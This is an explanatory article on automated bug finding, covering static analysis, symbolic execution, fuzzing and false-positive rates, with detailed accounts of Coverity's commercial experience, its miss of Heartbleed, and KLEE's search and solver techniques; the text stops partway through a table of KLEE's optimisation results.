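# Static analysis, fuzzing and the false-positive problem in automated bug finding, from Coverity to language models

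## Basic terms: how bug finders work and what counts as a false positive

Automated bug finding uses programs to search other programs for errors, called *bugs*. A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm, for instance by reading private data or taking over the machine. Programmers were already running Lint, a checker for C code, in the late 1970s. Since about 2000, such tools have found thousands of real flaws in widely used software. They have also reported many flaws that do not exist, and somebody has to read each of those reports to find out that it is wrong.

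*Static analysis* looks for bugs by examining code without running it. *Symbolic execution* runs a program with its inputs treated as unknowns, and solves for inputs that reach a given point. *Fuzzing* runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Six systems show how these techniques developed: Coverity, a static analyser on sale since the early 2000s; KLEE (2008) and Mayhem (2012), which execute programs symbolically; AFLFast (2016), a fuzzer; Driller (2016), which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution; and OSS-Fuzz (2016), Google's service for continuously fuzzing open source software. Since about 2023 there have also been *language-model finders*, in which a large language model reads code, and often runs tools, to report vulnerabilities.

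### What each kind of tool takes in and gives back

A static analyser takes a program as input, much as a compiler does, and produces a list of bug reports. The comparison comes from *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a paper by Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues from NIST, the US standards institute. The analyser checks the program against a set of rules, such as a ban on using memory after the program has released it. According to *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024), the techniques range from matching patterns in the text of the code to tracing how data moves through it, and some analysers also use symbolic execution. Each report, or *warning*, names a line and a rule, and a good one also gives the steps by which the program would go wrong. The analyser produces these warnings without running the program.

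False warnings can arise when an analyser reports a bug on a route through the program that no real run can take. For example, a function might open a file only when some setting is on, and later write to the file only when the same setting is on. An analyser that treats the two tests as unrelated will find a route on which the program writes to a file it never opened.

Symbolic execution deals with this case directly. *Automatically Assessing Vulnerabilities Discovered by Compositional Analysis* (2018) credits King with introducing it as a technique for testing software. Suppose a program reads a number x. The engine treats x as an unknown instead of picking a value, and at each branch it records what x must satisfy for the program to go that way. The constraints an input must meet to follow a particular path form the *path condition*, which starts as "true". At a test b, the engine adds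 "and b" to the condition on one branch and "and not b" on the other, a procedure that *Countering the Path Explosion Problem in the Symbolic Execution of Hardware Designs* (2023) sets out formally. The engine then passes the condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all the constraints at once. If there are none, the engine drops the path. It would do so if x had to be both at most 0 and greater than 1, an example from *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016), or if the setting had to be both on and off.

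If such values exist, the solver returns a concrete input that anyone can run. *Driller*, by Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, gives the example of a toy program that takes one branch only when the input is a number whose square is 152,399,025. Random guessing will almost never find that number, but a solver can return 12,345.

Symbolic execution suffers from *path explosion*, the exponential growth in the number of paths as a program branches. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) gives an example in which two independent tests on unknown values create four paths and a third makes eight. Thirty would create more than a billion. A loop whose length depends on the input can add paths without limit, so engines usually cap the number of iterations and miss bugs that need more. The engine also needs a model of everything outside the program, such as files and networks, and an error in that model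 can produce a wrong result.

Fuzzing instead runs a program on concrete inputs, with very little reasoning about its code. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1990 paper by Miller and colleagues about a program that generated random characters for another program to consume. A fuzzer needs a program it can run, usually some sample inputs called *seeds*, and what Manès and colleagues call a *bug oracle*, the mechanism that determines whether a run has gone wrong. Early fuzzers only checked whether the program crashed. A black-box fuzzer has access only to the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, typically by symbolic execution. Grey-box fuzzers collect a small amount of information from each run with little overhead, most often *coverage*, which is how much of a program's code a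 set of inputs has run.

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) is the best-known grey-box fuzzer. *The afl-fuzz approach*, from the documentation of its successor, AFL++, describes the loop in six steps. The user supplies some input files, which go into a queue. AFL takes the next file, trims it as far as it can without changing the program's behaviour, and makes many altered copies by flipping bits, adding or subtracting small numbers, and deleting or duplicating blocks. It runs the program on every copy. If a copy causes a jump between two pieces of code that no earlier input caused, AFL adds that copy to the queue to be altered further. It discards most other copies but saves any that crash the program. Then it takes the next file and repeats the process, commonly for days or weeks.

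Keeping the productive copies makes a large difference to how much code a fuzzer reaches. AFL++'s *Technical Details* reports a comparison on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files, with a dummy text file as the only seed. AFL's feedback loop reached 2,597 distinct jumps in the code, about ten times the 265 that blind mutation reached over a comparable number of runs. The developers ran this test themselves, on a single program. AFL also avoids path explosion, because it records individual jumps and roughly how often each occurred, and never compares whole paths.

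A fuzzer generates strings of bytes, but much of the code worth testing is in libraries, which run only when another program calls them. A *harness*, or fuzz target, is a small program that feeds the generated inputs to the code under test. LLVM's manual for *libFuzzer*, another widely used fuzzer, describes the harness as a single function that accepts an array of bytes and passes them to the library. A harness must tolerate any input, run fast and behave as predictably as possible. It must also use the library correctly, which *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (2026) defines as using the right types, initialising in the right order and making only valid changes of state. Writing a harness by hand requires a good understanding of the code.

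Crashes alone are a weak oracle, since a C program that reads one byte past the end of an array will often keep running. A *sanitizer* is a check that the compiler builds into a program to stop it when such an error occurs. The best-known one, AddressSanitizer, puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and keeps a record of which bytes the program may touch, which the program checks before each read or write. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) reports an average slowdown of 73% and over 300 previously unknown bugs found in the Chromium browser. The tool misses an access that overshoots its own block by enough to land inside another valid one.

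At the end of a campaign, the fuzzer reports each crash with the input that triggered it and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the program stopped. Some language-model bug finders produce only a written argument that a line of code is unsafe, which is the same kind of evidence as a static analyser's warning. Others run the program and attach an input, as a fuzzer does.

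### Counting the errors

A *false positive* is a report of a bug that does not exist. A *false negative* is a real bug that the tool misses. TP is the number of correct reports, FP is the number of false positives and FN is the number of false negatives. *Precision* is TP / (TP + FP), the share of reports that are correct. *Recall* is TP / (TP + FN), the share of real bugs that the tool reports. The *false discovery rate* is FP / (TP + FP), the share of reports that are wrong, or one minus precision.

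"False positive rate" has two meanings. In statistics it is the share of bug-free code that a tool wrongly flags. In writing about bug tools it usually means the false discovery rate, the share of the tool's reports that are wrong. For example, Sonar, which sells the static analyser SonarQube, advertises a "false positive rate" of 3.2%. That is a share of the more than 137 million issues on which its users gave feedback in 2025, so it does not measure how much clean code the tool flagged.

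The two numbers can differ greatly. For example, a detector might check 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, and catch 90% of the vulnerable ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not vulnerable | about 200 | about 9,780 | 9,980 |

In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of bug-free cases that a tool flags, which here is 2%. But only 18 of the roughly 218 reports are true, so about 92% of the reports are wrong. At half an hour per report, checking them all takes about 109 hours, or six hours per real bug.

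Most of the reports are wrong because the bugs are rare. If p is the share of functions that are vulnerable, r the recall and f the share of non-vulnerable functions that the detector flags, the false discovery rate is f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + rp). With p at 0.2%, even perfect recall would give 20 true reports and 200 false ones, so 91% would still be wrong. Cutting f tenfold, to 0.2%, lowers the share of wrong reports to about 53% and the checking time to roughly an hour per real bug found. On a test set in which half the functions are vulnerable, the original detector makes 4,500 true reports and 100 false ones, so only 2% of its reports are wrong. A good score on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to results on a real codebase unless one knows how rare the bugs are there.

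The numbers in the example are invented but plausible. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran eleven tools, including language-model detectors, general coding agents and traditional static analysers, on 24 open source projects or modules. They classed 5,896 of 6,442 sampled warnings as false, which is also about 92%. An AI agent did most of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples of it. The rates varied widely between tools, with the lowest about 9% on C and C++ code and 32% on Java. The half hour also seems reasonable, since the team spent more than 150 hours inspecting 355 reports by hand, or some 25 minutes each, although that included working out why the false ones were false.

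*Triage* means deciding whether a report is real, new and serious. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) puts false positives at very roughly 20% for any significant static tool, and argues that the code's owner can dismiss an irrelevant report quickly while an outsider may need much longer. It adds that correct reports nobody cares about, such as those in code that no one uses, usually outnumber the false ones. Developers also sometimes dismiss real bugs as false, so a team's recorded false discovery rate depends partly on the judgement of whoever did the triage.

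### Sound and unsound analysis

Rice's theorem implies that, for essentially any interesting question about what programs do, no analyser can avoid both false positives and missed bugs on every program. Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* calls an analysis *sound* if it reports all errors of the kind it looks for, and *complete* if it reports only real errors. A tool that flags every line is trivially sound, and a tool that flags nothing is trivially complete. A useful sound analyser over-approximates, which means it models everything the program could do plus some things it could not, and those extra behaviours cause its false positives. An *unsound* analysis leaves out some possible behaviour and can miss the bugs there.

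Almost every practical tool is unsound on purpose. *In Defense of Soundiness* reports no known realistic tool for analysing whole programs that avoids deliberately unsound choices. One of its examples is `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. The text may not exist until the program runs, so a sound analyser would have to assume that `eval` can do anything, and the results would be too vague to use. A practical analyser may instead assume that `eval` does nothing. Meyer holds that missing an error is in principle worse than raising a false alarm, but concludes that "false alarms kill an analyzer" because people stop reading the output. That seems right, and it means that a commercial tool's false negatives result partly from a decision about how many false alarms its users will tolerate.

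These terms are not used consistently. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University reverses their meanings in its coding guidelines, using "sound" for a tool that raises no false alarms. Smaragdakis (2016) points out that usage also varies with the type of tool, since a sound static analysis catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, which runs the program, warns only of true bugs.

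### What a crash proves

A fuzzer comes close to being sound in the dynamic sense, because it reports only things that happened. Its best evidence is a *reproducer*, an input or test that makes a reported bug happen again on the unmodified program. Brooks (2017), in *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques*, treats the ability to replay the triggering input as a basic design requirement. A maintainer can run the reproducer to see whether the program fails, without having to follow an argument about what the code might do. Sanitizer reports are also very reliable. Clang's *AddressSanitizer* documentation advises users who think they have a false positive to look again. Serebryany and colleagues found and fixed a few false positives during development, for instance when the compiler merged two small reads into one wide read that ran past the end of an object.

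A crash can still mislead, because the program that ran may differ from the program people use. Suppose a library requires its callers to initialise a structure before passing it in, and the harness skips that step. The library crashes and the sanitizer reports the crash accurately, but the bug is in the harness. *Orion* (2025) lists spurious crashes and misused interfaces among the results of poor harnesses. LLVM's manual also suggests making a special build for fuzzing, with obstacles such as checksums and random seeds switched off and a label that includes the words "unsafe for production". An input that crashes this build needs to be run again on the ordinary one. Some crashes also depend on timing or chance. Google's *Glossary* for its fuzzing system ClusterFuzz defines a crash as reliably reproducible only if the same input consistently produces the same failure.

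A repeatable crash in the ordinary program may be a bug but not a vulnerability. According to AFL++'s documentation, it is often ambiguous whether an attacker could use a crash. The number of crashes also does not equal the number of bugs. AFL counts a crash as unique if its run includes a jump that no earlier crash had, or lacks one that all earlier crashes shared. AFL may therefore count one bug several times if the program can reach it by several routes, particularly early in a fuzzing campaign.

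## Coverity: static analysis and the trust of its users

Static analysis produces no crash or reproducer, so a programmer who gets a warning has to read the code and decide whether to believe it. A company that sells a static analyser depends on those decisions. Coverity is a useful case because the people who built it wrote frankly about the experience, most fully in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010). They were describing their own product, and they warn against drawing lessons from a single example, but much of what they describe is unflattering to them.

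### From a Stanford checker to a product

Coverity grew out of a research checker that Dawson Engler's group at Stanford University began building in 1999. The group would write new checks, run them over a few million lines of code, usually the Linux kernel, count the bugs and publish a paper. Even the primitive early versions found hundreds of errors. By 2002 the count for Linux had passed 2,000 and companies were asking for access to the tool, according to the group's slides, *System specific static bug finding tricks bitter experience open problem*. Coverity began selling it that year. By December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it, with a little over a billion lines of code in total.

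The tool works because many programming rules correspond to recognisable operations in source code. For example, a program must release any lock it takes. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The checker looks for a call that takes a lock and follows the code forward from there. It reports any path that ends without releasing the lock, or that takes the same lock twice. *A couple billion lines of code later*, an earlier set of slides on the same subject by Chou, Chelf and colleagues, gives an example from Linux. A function takes the kernel's lock and then tests a counter. If the counter is zero, the function prints a message and returns before reaching the code that releases the lock.

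The checker follows calls into other functions and keeps track of where each call came from. Paths multiply as quickly here as in symbolic execution, so the tool records the states it has already checked at each point in the code. If two paths reach the same point with the same lock held, the lock rule will give the same result for both from there on, so the tool follows only one.

The research version gained some ability to recognise impossible paths only towards the end of the project. Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues found in *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking* (2004) that, before then, the checker often made false reports about functions that test the same flag before taking a lock and before releasing it. On one version of Linux, the lock checker made 16 correct reports and 50 false ones, a false discovery rate of 76%. Later versions handled the repeated flag test.

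Coverity was also unsound on purpose. If a construct caused many false reports or was hard to analyse, the tool could skip it, and in extreme cases it skipped whole functions or files. It often skipped assembly code, sometimes by using a search-and-replace step to hide blocks of assembly before analysis began. Bessey and colleagues wanted to find as many serious bugs as possible with few false reports, and never claimed to show that a program had no errors left. Researchers found this approach controversial around 2000, but by 2010 it had become normal for commercial tools.

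### A bug in the X Window System

Finding one of the authors' favourite bugs took almost none of this machinery. The X Window System, which draws the graphical display on many Unix and Linux computers, could run with the powers of root, the administrator account, even when an ordinary user started it. It therefore had to refuse certain risky options to ordinary users. Unix keeps two user numbers for each running program. The function `getuid` returns the number of the person who started it, and `geteuid` returns the number whose powers it is using. Root is number 0. The code was meant to print an error and exit if the person was not root but the program had root's powers. The programmer wrote the test as `getuid() != 0 && geteuid == 0`, without parentheses after `geteuid`.

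In C, a function's name without parentheses stands for the function's address in memory. No function has the address 0, so `geteuid == 0` is always false. This makes the whole condition false, so the program never refused anybody, and any local user could gain root access. According to Chou and colleagues, the first exploit appeared five hours after the hole was publicly reported.

A checker can find this mistake by looking at one line, without knowing which paths are possible or where a value came from, because comparing a function's address with zero makes no sense anywhere. The warning is also easy to explain. Maxwell's *Static Analysis Use Case* shows the tool's message for the same kind of mistake in Samba, a file-sharing program, which included the question of whether the programmer had intended to call the function. Scott McPeak, who co-wrote the 2010 article, had written the check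 as a quick hack to get to know the system, and Coverity shipped it because there was no reason not to.

Chou and colleagues recommend a broader version of the idea, which is to look for code that contradicts itself. A line that uses a pointer implies that the pointer points to something, or in other words is not null. If a later line tests whether the same pointer is null, one of the two lines is probably wrong, and nobody has to write a rule in advance to find the error. In Linux this check found 102 bugs with only 4 false reports. A check for code that tests a pointer and then uses it regardless found 79 bugs with 26 false reports. During a trial at a maker of chemotherapy machines, the customer's staff ran out of the meeting to fix a bug exposed by a check for code that can never run. A function tested for the same tube twice and so never handled the other one.

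### Code the tool could not see or parse

Bessey and colleagues' rule of thumb is that ten times more code means ten times more bugs. What Coverity could find was therefore limited first by how much of a customer's code it could read, and reading that code was much harder than the company expected.

A large C program consists of many files, and a build system compiles each one with its own options. To analyse the program properly, the tool needs the same files and options, but customers refused to let outsiders change anything in their build systems. Coverity's first solution was to run `make`, a standard build program, record the commands it printed, and run them again with the checker in place of the compiler. This failed with the first customer who used a different build program. At another customer, the script misread the name of a directory, moved to the top of the file system, and ran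 the build's clean-up command there with root privileges, which deleted every file on the machine.

The replacement monitors every system call the build makes to determine which compiler ran, with which options and in which directory. The user only has to type `cov-build` in front of the usual build command. Chou and colleagues say this was probably the crucial technical feature behind the company's early success, and wonder whether in the early 2000s it mattered more than the quality of the analysis.

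The tool then had to parse the code it found, and much of the C that companies write is not standard, because programmers write whatever their own compiler accepts. Coverity's engineers met a function with two parameters of the same name and a number with an underscore in the middle, both of which a standard parser rejects. Such a line often sits in a header, which many other files include, so it can stop the tool from reading the entire program. The customer would conclude that a tool that could not parse C was unlikely to find bugs in it.

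Coverity licensed a commercial parser from Edison Design Group, which had worked on parsing since 1989, but by early 2009 Coverity had still altered it in more than 400 places. It also wrote code to translate each compiler's own dialect into something the parser could handle, up to 1,861 lines for one compiler. A full-time team worked only on these parsing problems. Customers almost never let the company see the code that had failed to parse, so sales engineers retyped it from memory.

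None of this shows up in a false discovery rate. A file that the tool cannot parse yields no reports, so any bugs in it are false negatives that nobody counts.

### What false positives did to users

New customers usually first saw Coverity's tool in a trial. A salesperson and an engineer visited the company, ran the tool over code they had never seen, often millions of lines, and presented the results the same afternoon or the next day. They had no time to weed out bad reports, and the engineer had to explain them on the spot to the code's developers.

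In Bessey and colleagues' experience, a false-positive rate above 30% easily causes problems. People start to ignore the tool, and real bugs get lost among the false ones. Users who distrust the tool also label complicated true bugs as false, which raises its apparent error rate and lowers trust further. Coverity aimed for a rate below 20% on the checkers it called stable. When reducing false positives meant missing some bugs, it typically chose to reduce false positives.

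The overall percentage also doesn't reflect differences between reports. The first few matter far more than the rest, and people tend to dismiss the tool if roughly the first three are false. An obviously stupid false positive does more damage than an ordinary one, partly because of office politics. An expensive tool needs a champion inside the customer's organisation, and the champion's rivals can ridicule a silly report.

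Many of the reports that users marked as false positives were correct. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array, though it only allows a program to point there. Another defended using memory after releasing it, arguing that nothing had allocated memory in between. Most people were not so badly mistaken, but they commonly marked a report as false if they did not understand it. Coverity's developers had expected better analysis to get rid of false positives, but gave up that expectation when they saw that correct reports could cause the same loss of trust.

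The 30% and 20% figures are rules of thumb from selling one product, mostly to programmers checking their own code. Chou and colleagues note that some users, including security specialists, accept 70% or more. At 70%, a reader goes through a little over three reports for each real bug, which is acceptable to someone whose job is to find vulnerabilities but annoying to someone with other work to do.

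Some evidence of the loss of trust comes from outside Coverity's sales meetings. In *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, Guo and Engler studied 2,125 Coverity reports on the Linux kernel from February 2006 to December 2007, of which developers had triaged 61%. For the two checkers with the highest false positive rates, developers triaged 72% of the reports in the first scan but only 37% and 41% in later scans. For all checkers together, the rate fell only from 63% to 59%. One developer told the researchers that false positives lower a maintainer's trust and make later reports more likely to be overlooked.

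Contrary to the pattern, triage of the checker with the third-highest rate rose slightly, though it had produced only 42 reports. Developers also tended to skip reports that required a lot of reading, so difficulty may explain part of the drop. Engler also worked on both the tool and the study. But the kernel developers did not have to look at any of these reports, and the checkers they moved away from most were the two noisiest, as Bessey and colleagues' account predicts.

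### What the company gave up

Coverity dropped some checks that it knew how to write. The clearest case is concurrency errors, in which two parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Engler and Ashcraft had shown in *RacerX* that the Stanford group could find these errors, but for many years the commercial product did not look for them because they were hard to explain to many users. To accept a warning, a user has to repeat the tool's reasoning, and every extra step is another chance to get lost. Bessey and colleagues therefore preferred errors found with little analysis to errors found with a lot.

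Users never see the analysis that removes false reports and don't have to follow it, so it could become far more sophisticated in the product than in the research version. The range of bugs the product looked for, however, lagged behind the research version in some ways.

Users also wanted the same results every time, even after they had changed their code or upgraded the tool. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and the staff had fixed about 1,200 of them by the time the company upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had undone his people's work, and also that the old version had missed so much. Coverity called such changes in results *churn* and tried to keep them below 5% per release. That ruled out any technique that might exceed the limit, including all randomisation, even though random search is a simple way to handle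 too many paths. Time limits were a last resort, because a slower machine would then give different results.

Chou and colleagues describe how easily the results could change. To save time, the tool skipped a path if each lock held on it had been held on some earlier path to the same point, even if no earlier path had held that combination. The paths it skipped therefore depended on the order in which it explored them. Version 2.0 took the "true" side of each branch first and version 3.0 the "false" side, and the reported errors fluctuated by 20%. The tool could also reuse what it had inferred about each function in an earlier run, which reduced false positives and found more bugs. Customers commonly turned this off because it made the results of a second run differ from those of the first.

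### Ranking reports, and counting the ones nobody acts on

A tool can also protect its users' patience by showing the most likely bugs first. *Z-Ranking* (Kremenek and Engler, 2003) does this with statistical tests that identify bursts of suspect reports. Mistakes in an analysis often cause such bursts. In one Linux driver file, for example, a single kind of lock that the checker could not handle led to 14 false reports. So if a rule seems to be broken repeatedly in one place, the analysis may well be at fault.

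Its order stays fixed while the user works through the list. Kremenek and colleagues wanted the order to improve each time the user judged a report. In their Linux data, 35% of the reports shared a function with at least one other report. Of these, 85% were in functions where the reports were either all real bugs or all false, against 41% when the researchers shuffled the reports randomly. A verdict on one report is therefore strong evidence about others in the same function. A report picked at random had a 65% chance of being a real bug. That chance was 91% if another report in the same function had proved real, and 22% if another had proved false.

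Feedback-Rank estimates the probability that each report is real and shows the user the most likely one. After the user judges it, the method recalculates the probabilities of the rest. When several reports are about equally likely, it picks the one whose verdict would reveal most about the others. Compared with random order, it reduced the average number of false positives before each bug by a factor of two to eight. Random order is a weak baseline, but the method needs only the analyser's list of reports, so it could work with almost any tool. More recently, researchers have used language models to filter static warnings.

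Coverity's product did not use ranking of this kind, because the order of reports would have changed after every verdict, and users who thought of the tool as a compiler wanted the same results every time. Chou and colleagues list ranking among the things given up for that consistency, and put the loss at a factor of ten.

Programmers' reactions caused similar trouble at Google, which measured them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* defines an *effective false positive* as a report after which developers take no positive action. This includes correct reports that developers misunderstand and ignore, but excludes wrong reports that lead them to tidy up the code anyway.

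The definition came out of several failures with FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. In one week in 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them, but only 16% led to a fix. Many of the bugs were real but not worth fixing.

Google now limits effective false positives according to where a warning appears. Checks built into the compiler must produce none, since they would stop correct code from building. Checks that comment on proposed changes during code review must stay below 10%. Each comment has a "Please fix" button and a "Not useful" button, and if the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%, the responsible team switches the analyser off until its author improves it. According to a footnote, the first author chose 10% somewhat arbitrarily, though other companies ended up with similar limits. Google later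 reported an overall rate just below 5%.

Sometimes a better message is enough to convince users that a warning is correct. Users complained about once a week that one check's warning was wrong, but it was right every time. The team rewrote the message to explain the rule that people were misunderstanding, and the complaints stopped.

This seems a better measure of whether a tool wastes people's time than the false discovery rate, but it is a poor guide to how many bugs remain. A serious flaw that is hard to explain counts against the analyser that found it, so developers can easily improve the score by no longer looking for such flaws. Google's widely used analysers are relatively simple, and almost all of them examine one function at a time. Facebook runs deeper analyses on very large programs. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues describe the aim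 as a balance between missed bugs and reports that nobody acts on.

### Heartbleed

Users don't complain about bugs the tool misses. Chou and colleagues had pointed out years earlier that when the company fixes the false positives users see, each fix may hide a real bug without anyone noticing. They added that the company favoured such fixes anyway.

Heartbleed, a widely noticed bug that became public in April 2014, was in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt traffic. Someone could send a server a short message and claim that it was a long one. The server would send back as many bytes as the sender had claimed, without checking the message's real length, and so reveal whatever lay next in its memory.

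Coverity could in principle find such errors, but it missed Heartbleed. It treats data from outside the program as *tainted*, and warns if tainted data reaches a dangerous operation, such as the length of a memory copy, without being checked. In *Heartbleed and Static Analysis*, the computer scientist John Regehr reports that he reran Coverity after removing OpenSSL's own system for managing memory, which can confuse analysers. He got 173 new reports, none of them about Heartbleed. Andy Chou, Coverity's chief technology officer, then told him that changing the settings did not help either. In *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, Regehr explains that the path from where the data enters the program to the faulty copy was too complicated for Coverity to follow.

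Black Duck, which now sells Coverity, explains in *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis* that tracing tainted data that far is difficult without many false positives or very slow analysis, and that Coverity missed the bug because it had to balance these concerns. GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* reports that CodeSonar, the company's rival analyser, also missed the bug at first.

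Within days, Coverity's engineers had a prototype that found Heartbleed. They gave up on tracing the data's route from the network to the faulty copy and looked for a clue near the copy itself. Numbers sent over a network have their bytes in a standard order, the reverse of the order most processors use, so a program that reads one usually has to swap its bytes. Programs seldom swap bytes for other reasons. The new check therefore treats a number as tainted if the program has swapped its bytes and reassembled them, and reports a problem only if the number then reaches a dangerous use without a proper test.

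Readers of Regehr's post objected that graphics and cryptographic code also swap bytes. Regehr answered that this did not seem to cause many false alarms in OpenSSL, perhaps because such data rarely ends up as the length of a copy. The check did flag a handful of other places in OpenSSL, which Coverity believed, or hoped, were false positives. On 25 April, less than three weeks after the bug became public, Coverity (2014) offered the check to customers and promised, on its own assessment, no significant increase in false reports.

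Finding a known bug is easy, and the company had only begun to test whether the new check could find unknown bugs of the same kind without too many false positives. The check at least does not depend on anything specific to OpenSSL. Like the check that found the X bug, it relies on an easily computed local clue about what programmers normally do. Coverity could have added it years earlier without users losing patience, if anyone had thought of it, so the company's caution about false positives explains only part of why it missed the OpenSSL bug.

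### Coverity Scan

OpenSSL's developers began actively using Coverity Scan, a free service for open source projects, only after Heartbleed. Tim Hudson, a co-founder of OpenSSL, says in an interview in Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015) that the team used the updated reports to look for the same mistake elsewhere.

Scan started in March 2006 with 35 projects and money from the US Department of Homeland Security. Developers of Samba, one of the early users, marked 13 of 216 reports as false, or 6%, by Maxwell's count. By the end of 2014, developers had fixed more than 240,000 defects through the service, nearly 152,000 of them that year. Synopsys, which had bought Coverity in 2014, counted more than 5,100 projects by July 2015.

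Coverity Scan now has more than 9,700 projects and 54,000 developers, according to its home page. The free service tends to use an older version than the commercial product. Its last announced upgrade, in July 2025, was to version 2024.12, while Black Duck's *Coverity on Polaris 2026.3.0 Release* (2026) announced version 2026.3.0 for paying customers in May 2026.

OpenSSL still uses Coverity Scan. In December 2025 its page there, *openssl/openssl*, showed 1,884 defects in total, of which 1,593 were fixed and 5 outstanding. The other 286, about 15%, presumably include the reports that developers dismissed as false or harmless. Even if all of them were false, the share would be below the 20% that Coverity aimed for. However, a defect can also be counted as fixed when it disappears because someone rewrote the code around it.

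## KLEE: symbolic execution with tests that can be rerun

Unlike a warning from Coverity, a bug report from KLEE includes an input that a programmer can use to reproduce the failure. KLEE also came out of Dawson Engler's group at Stanford, and Cadar, Dunbar and Engler described it in *KLEE* (2008). For each path through a C program that reaches new code or an error, KLEE produces a test, a concrete set of arguments and files that sends the ordinary program down the same path.

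### Three paths through a small function

Cadar and Engler had explained the method in *Execution Generated Test Cases* (2005) with a deliberately faulty function, `bad_abs`, which should return the absolute value of a 32-bit integer x. It correctly returns −x when x is below 0, but wrongly does the same when x is 12,345,678. Otherwise it returns x.

Symbolic execution starts with x as an unknown that could be any 32-bit number. At the first test, x may or may not be negative, so the engine splits the run in two. One copy adds x < 0 to its path condition and returns −x, and the solver finds a value that satisfies the condition, such as −1. The other copy reaches the second test with the condition x ≥ 0. Both outcomes are possible there too, so it splits again. The solver produces one input for each of the three finished paths.

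| Path condition | Input from the solver | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| x ≥ 0 and x = 12,345,678 | 12,345,678 | −12,345,678 | no |
| x ≥ 0 and x ≠ 12,345,678 | 1 | 1 | yes |

A random 32-bit number equals 12,345,678 about once in 4.3 billion tries. At a thousand tries a second, a random tester would need about 50 days on average to hit that value. If reaching the fault required two such matches, on two separate numbers, the tester would need more than 500 million years.

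The three inputs still don't cover every number. The most negative 32-bit integer has no positive counterpart, so `bad_abs` also gets it wrong, and testing −1 does not reveal this. The function also returns normally on all three paths, so someone has to say which result is wrong. Cadar and Engler suggest writing down the right answer for each generated input, which is much easier than specifying what the function should do in general.

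KLEE needs no such help with operations that are errors in any program, such as division by zero. Before a division, it uses the solver to check whether any value the path condition allows would make the divisor zero. If so, it produces a test that triggers the error, then continues with the added condition that the divisor is not zero. It also checks whether the address in each memory access could lie outside the object. Each of these checks covers all the possible values on a path at once.

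In one demonstration, Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on the MINIX operating system's version of `tr`, a 169-line program that replaces or deletes characters. In two minutes, KLEE produced 37 tests that together ran every executable statement. It also found a place where the code moves two characters ahead in a string without checking whether the string has ended.

### Choosing which path to run next

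Real programs split far more often than `bad_abs`. Cadar and colleagues' main test was on the GNU Coreutils, the basic Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`. With memory capped at 1 GB, the number of unfinished paths that KLEE held at once peaked at 51,385 for the average program. KLEE can hold so many because paths share each object in memory until one of them changes it. (Mayhem later handled the shortage of memory differently.)

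KLEE can't finish all these paths in the time available, so the order in which it runs them matters a lot. It alternates between two ways of choosing which path to run next.

*Random path selection* starts at the root of the tree of splits and picks a side at random at each one until it reaches an unfinished path. This prevents a loop that keeps splitting from crowding out other paths with near-identical ones. Suppose a loop on one side of the first split has produced 999 unfinished paths and the other side has one. A uniform draw from all unfinished paths would pick the lone path once in a thousand times, while random path selection picks it half the time. The method also favours paths that have split only a few times, which have fewer constraints on their inputs and so more freedom to reach new code.

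*Coverage-optimised search* steers KLEE away from code it has already run. It picks paths at random, weighting each one by how close it is to an instruction that KLEE has not yet run, the function calls in progress, and whether the path recently reached new code.

Alternating between the two search methods wastes some time when one is doing much better than the other, but it protects the search if one gets stuck. KLEE also limits how long a path may run before switching to another, because an instruction that needs the solver can take much longer than a simple addition.

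Random path selection has held up well. In *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared 14 strategies on KLEE, with five ten-hour runs of each, and counted the distinct errors that sanitizers reported when the tests were rerun. Across 11 programs, random path selection on its own found 81 errors, more than any other strategy except the team's own method, which found 87. EMPC, a strategy from 2025, found 70. Random path selection covered about 42% fewer lines on average than the team's method, so coverage is an imperfect guide to how many bugs a search will find.

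### Asking the solver fewer questions

KLEE calls its constraint solver at every branch that depends on an unknown value and at every dangerous operation. Without optimisation, these calls took about 92% of the running time. Two optimisations produced most of the improvement.

The first, *constraint independence*, leaves out constraints that don't affect the answer. If a path requires i < j, j < 20 and k > 0, and KLEE is checking whether i could be 20, it can leave out k > 0.

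The second is a cache of earlier answers, which KLEE can reuse for questions that are similar but not identical. If the solver has found that i < 10 and i = 10 cannot both hold, adding j = 12 cannot make the constraints satisfiable, so KLEE can answer "impossible" at once. Dropping constraints never invalidates a solution, so if i = 5, j = 8 satisfies both i < 10 and j = 8, it also satisfies i < 10 alone. When KLEE adds a constraint, such as i ≠ 3, the old solution often still works, and checking it takes very little computation.

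To measure the effect of the two techniques, Cadar and colleagues ran a large sample of Coreutils programs for five minutes each with neither, then repeated the same work with each technique alone and with both.

| Optimisation | Queries to the solver | Total time (seconds) | Solver time (seconds) |
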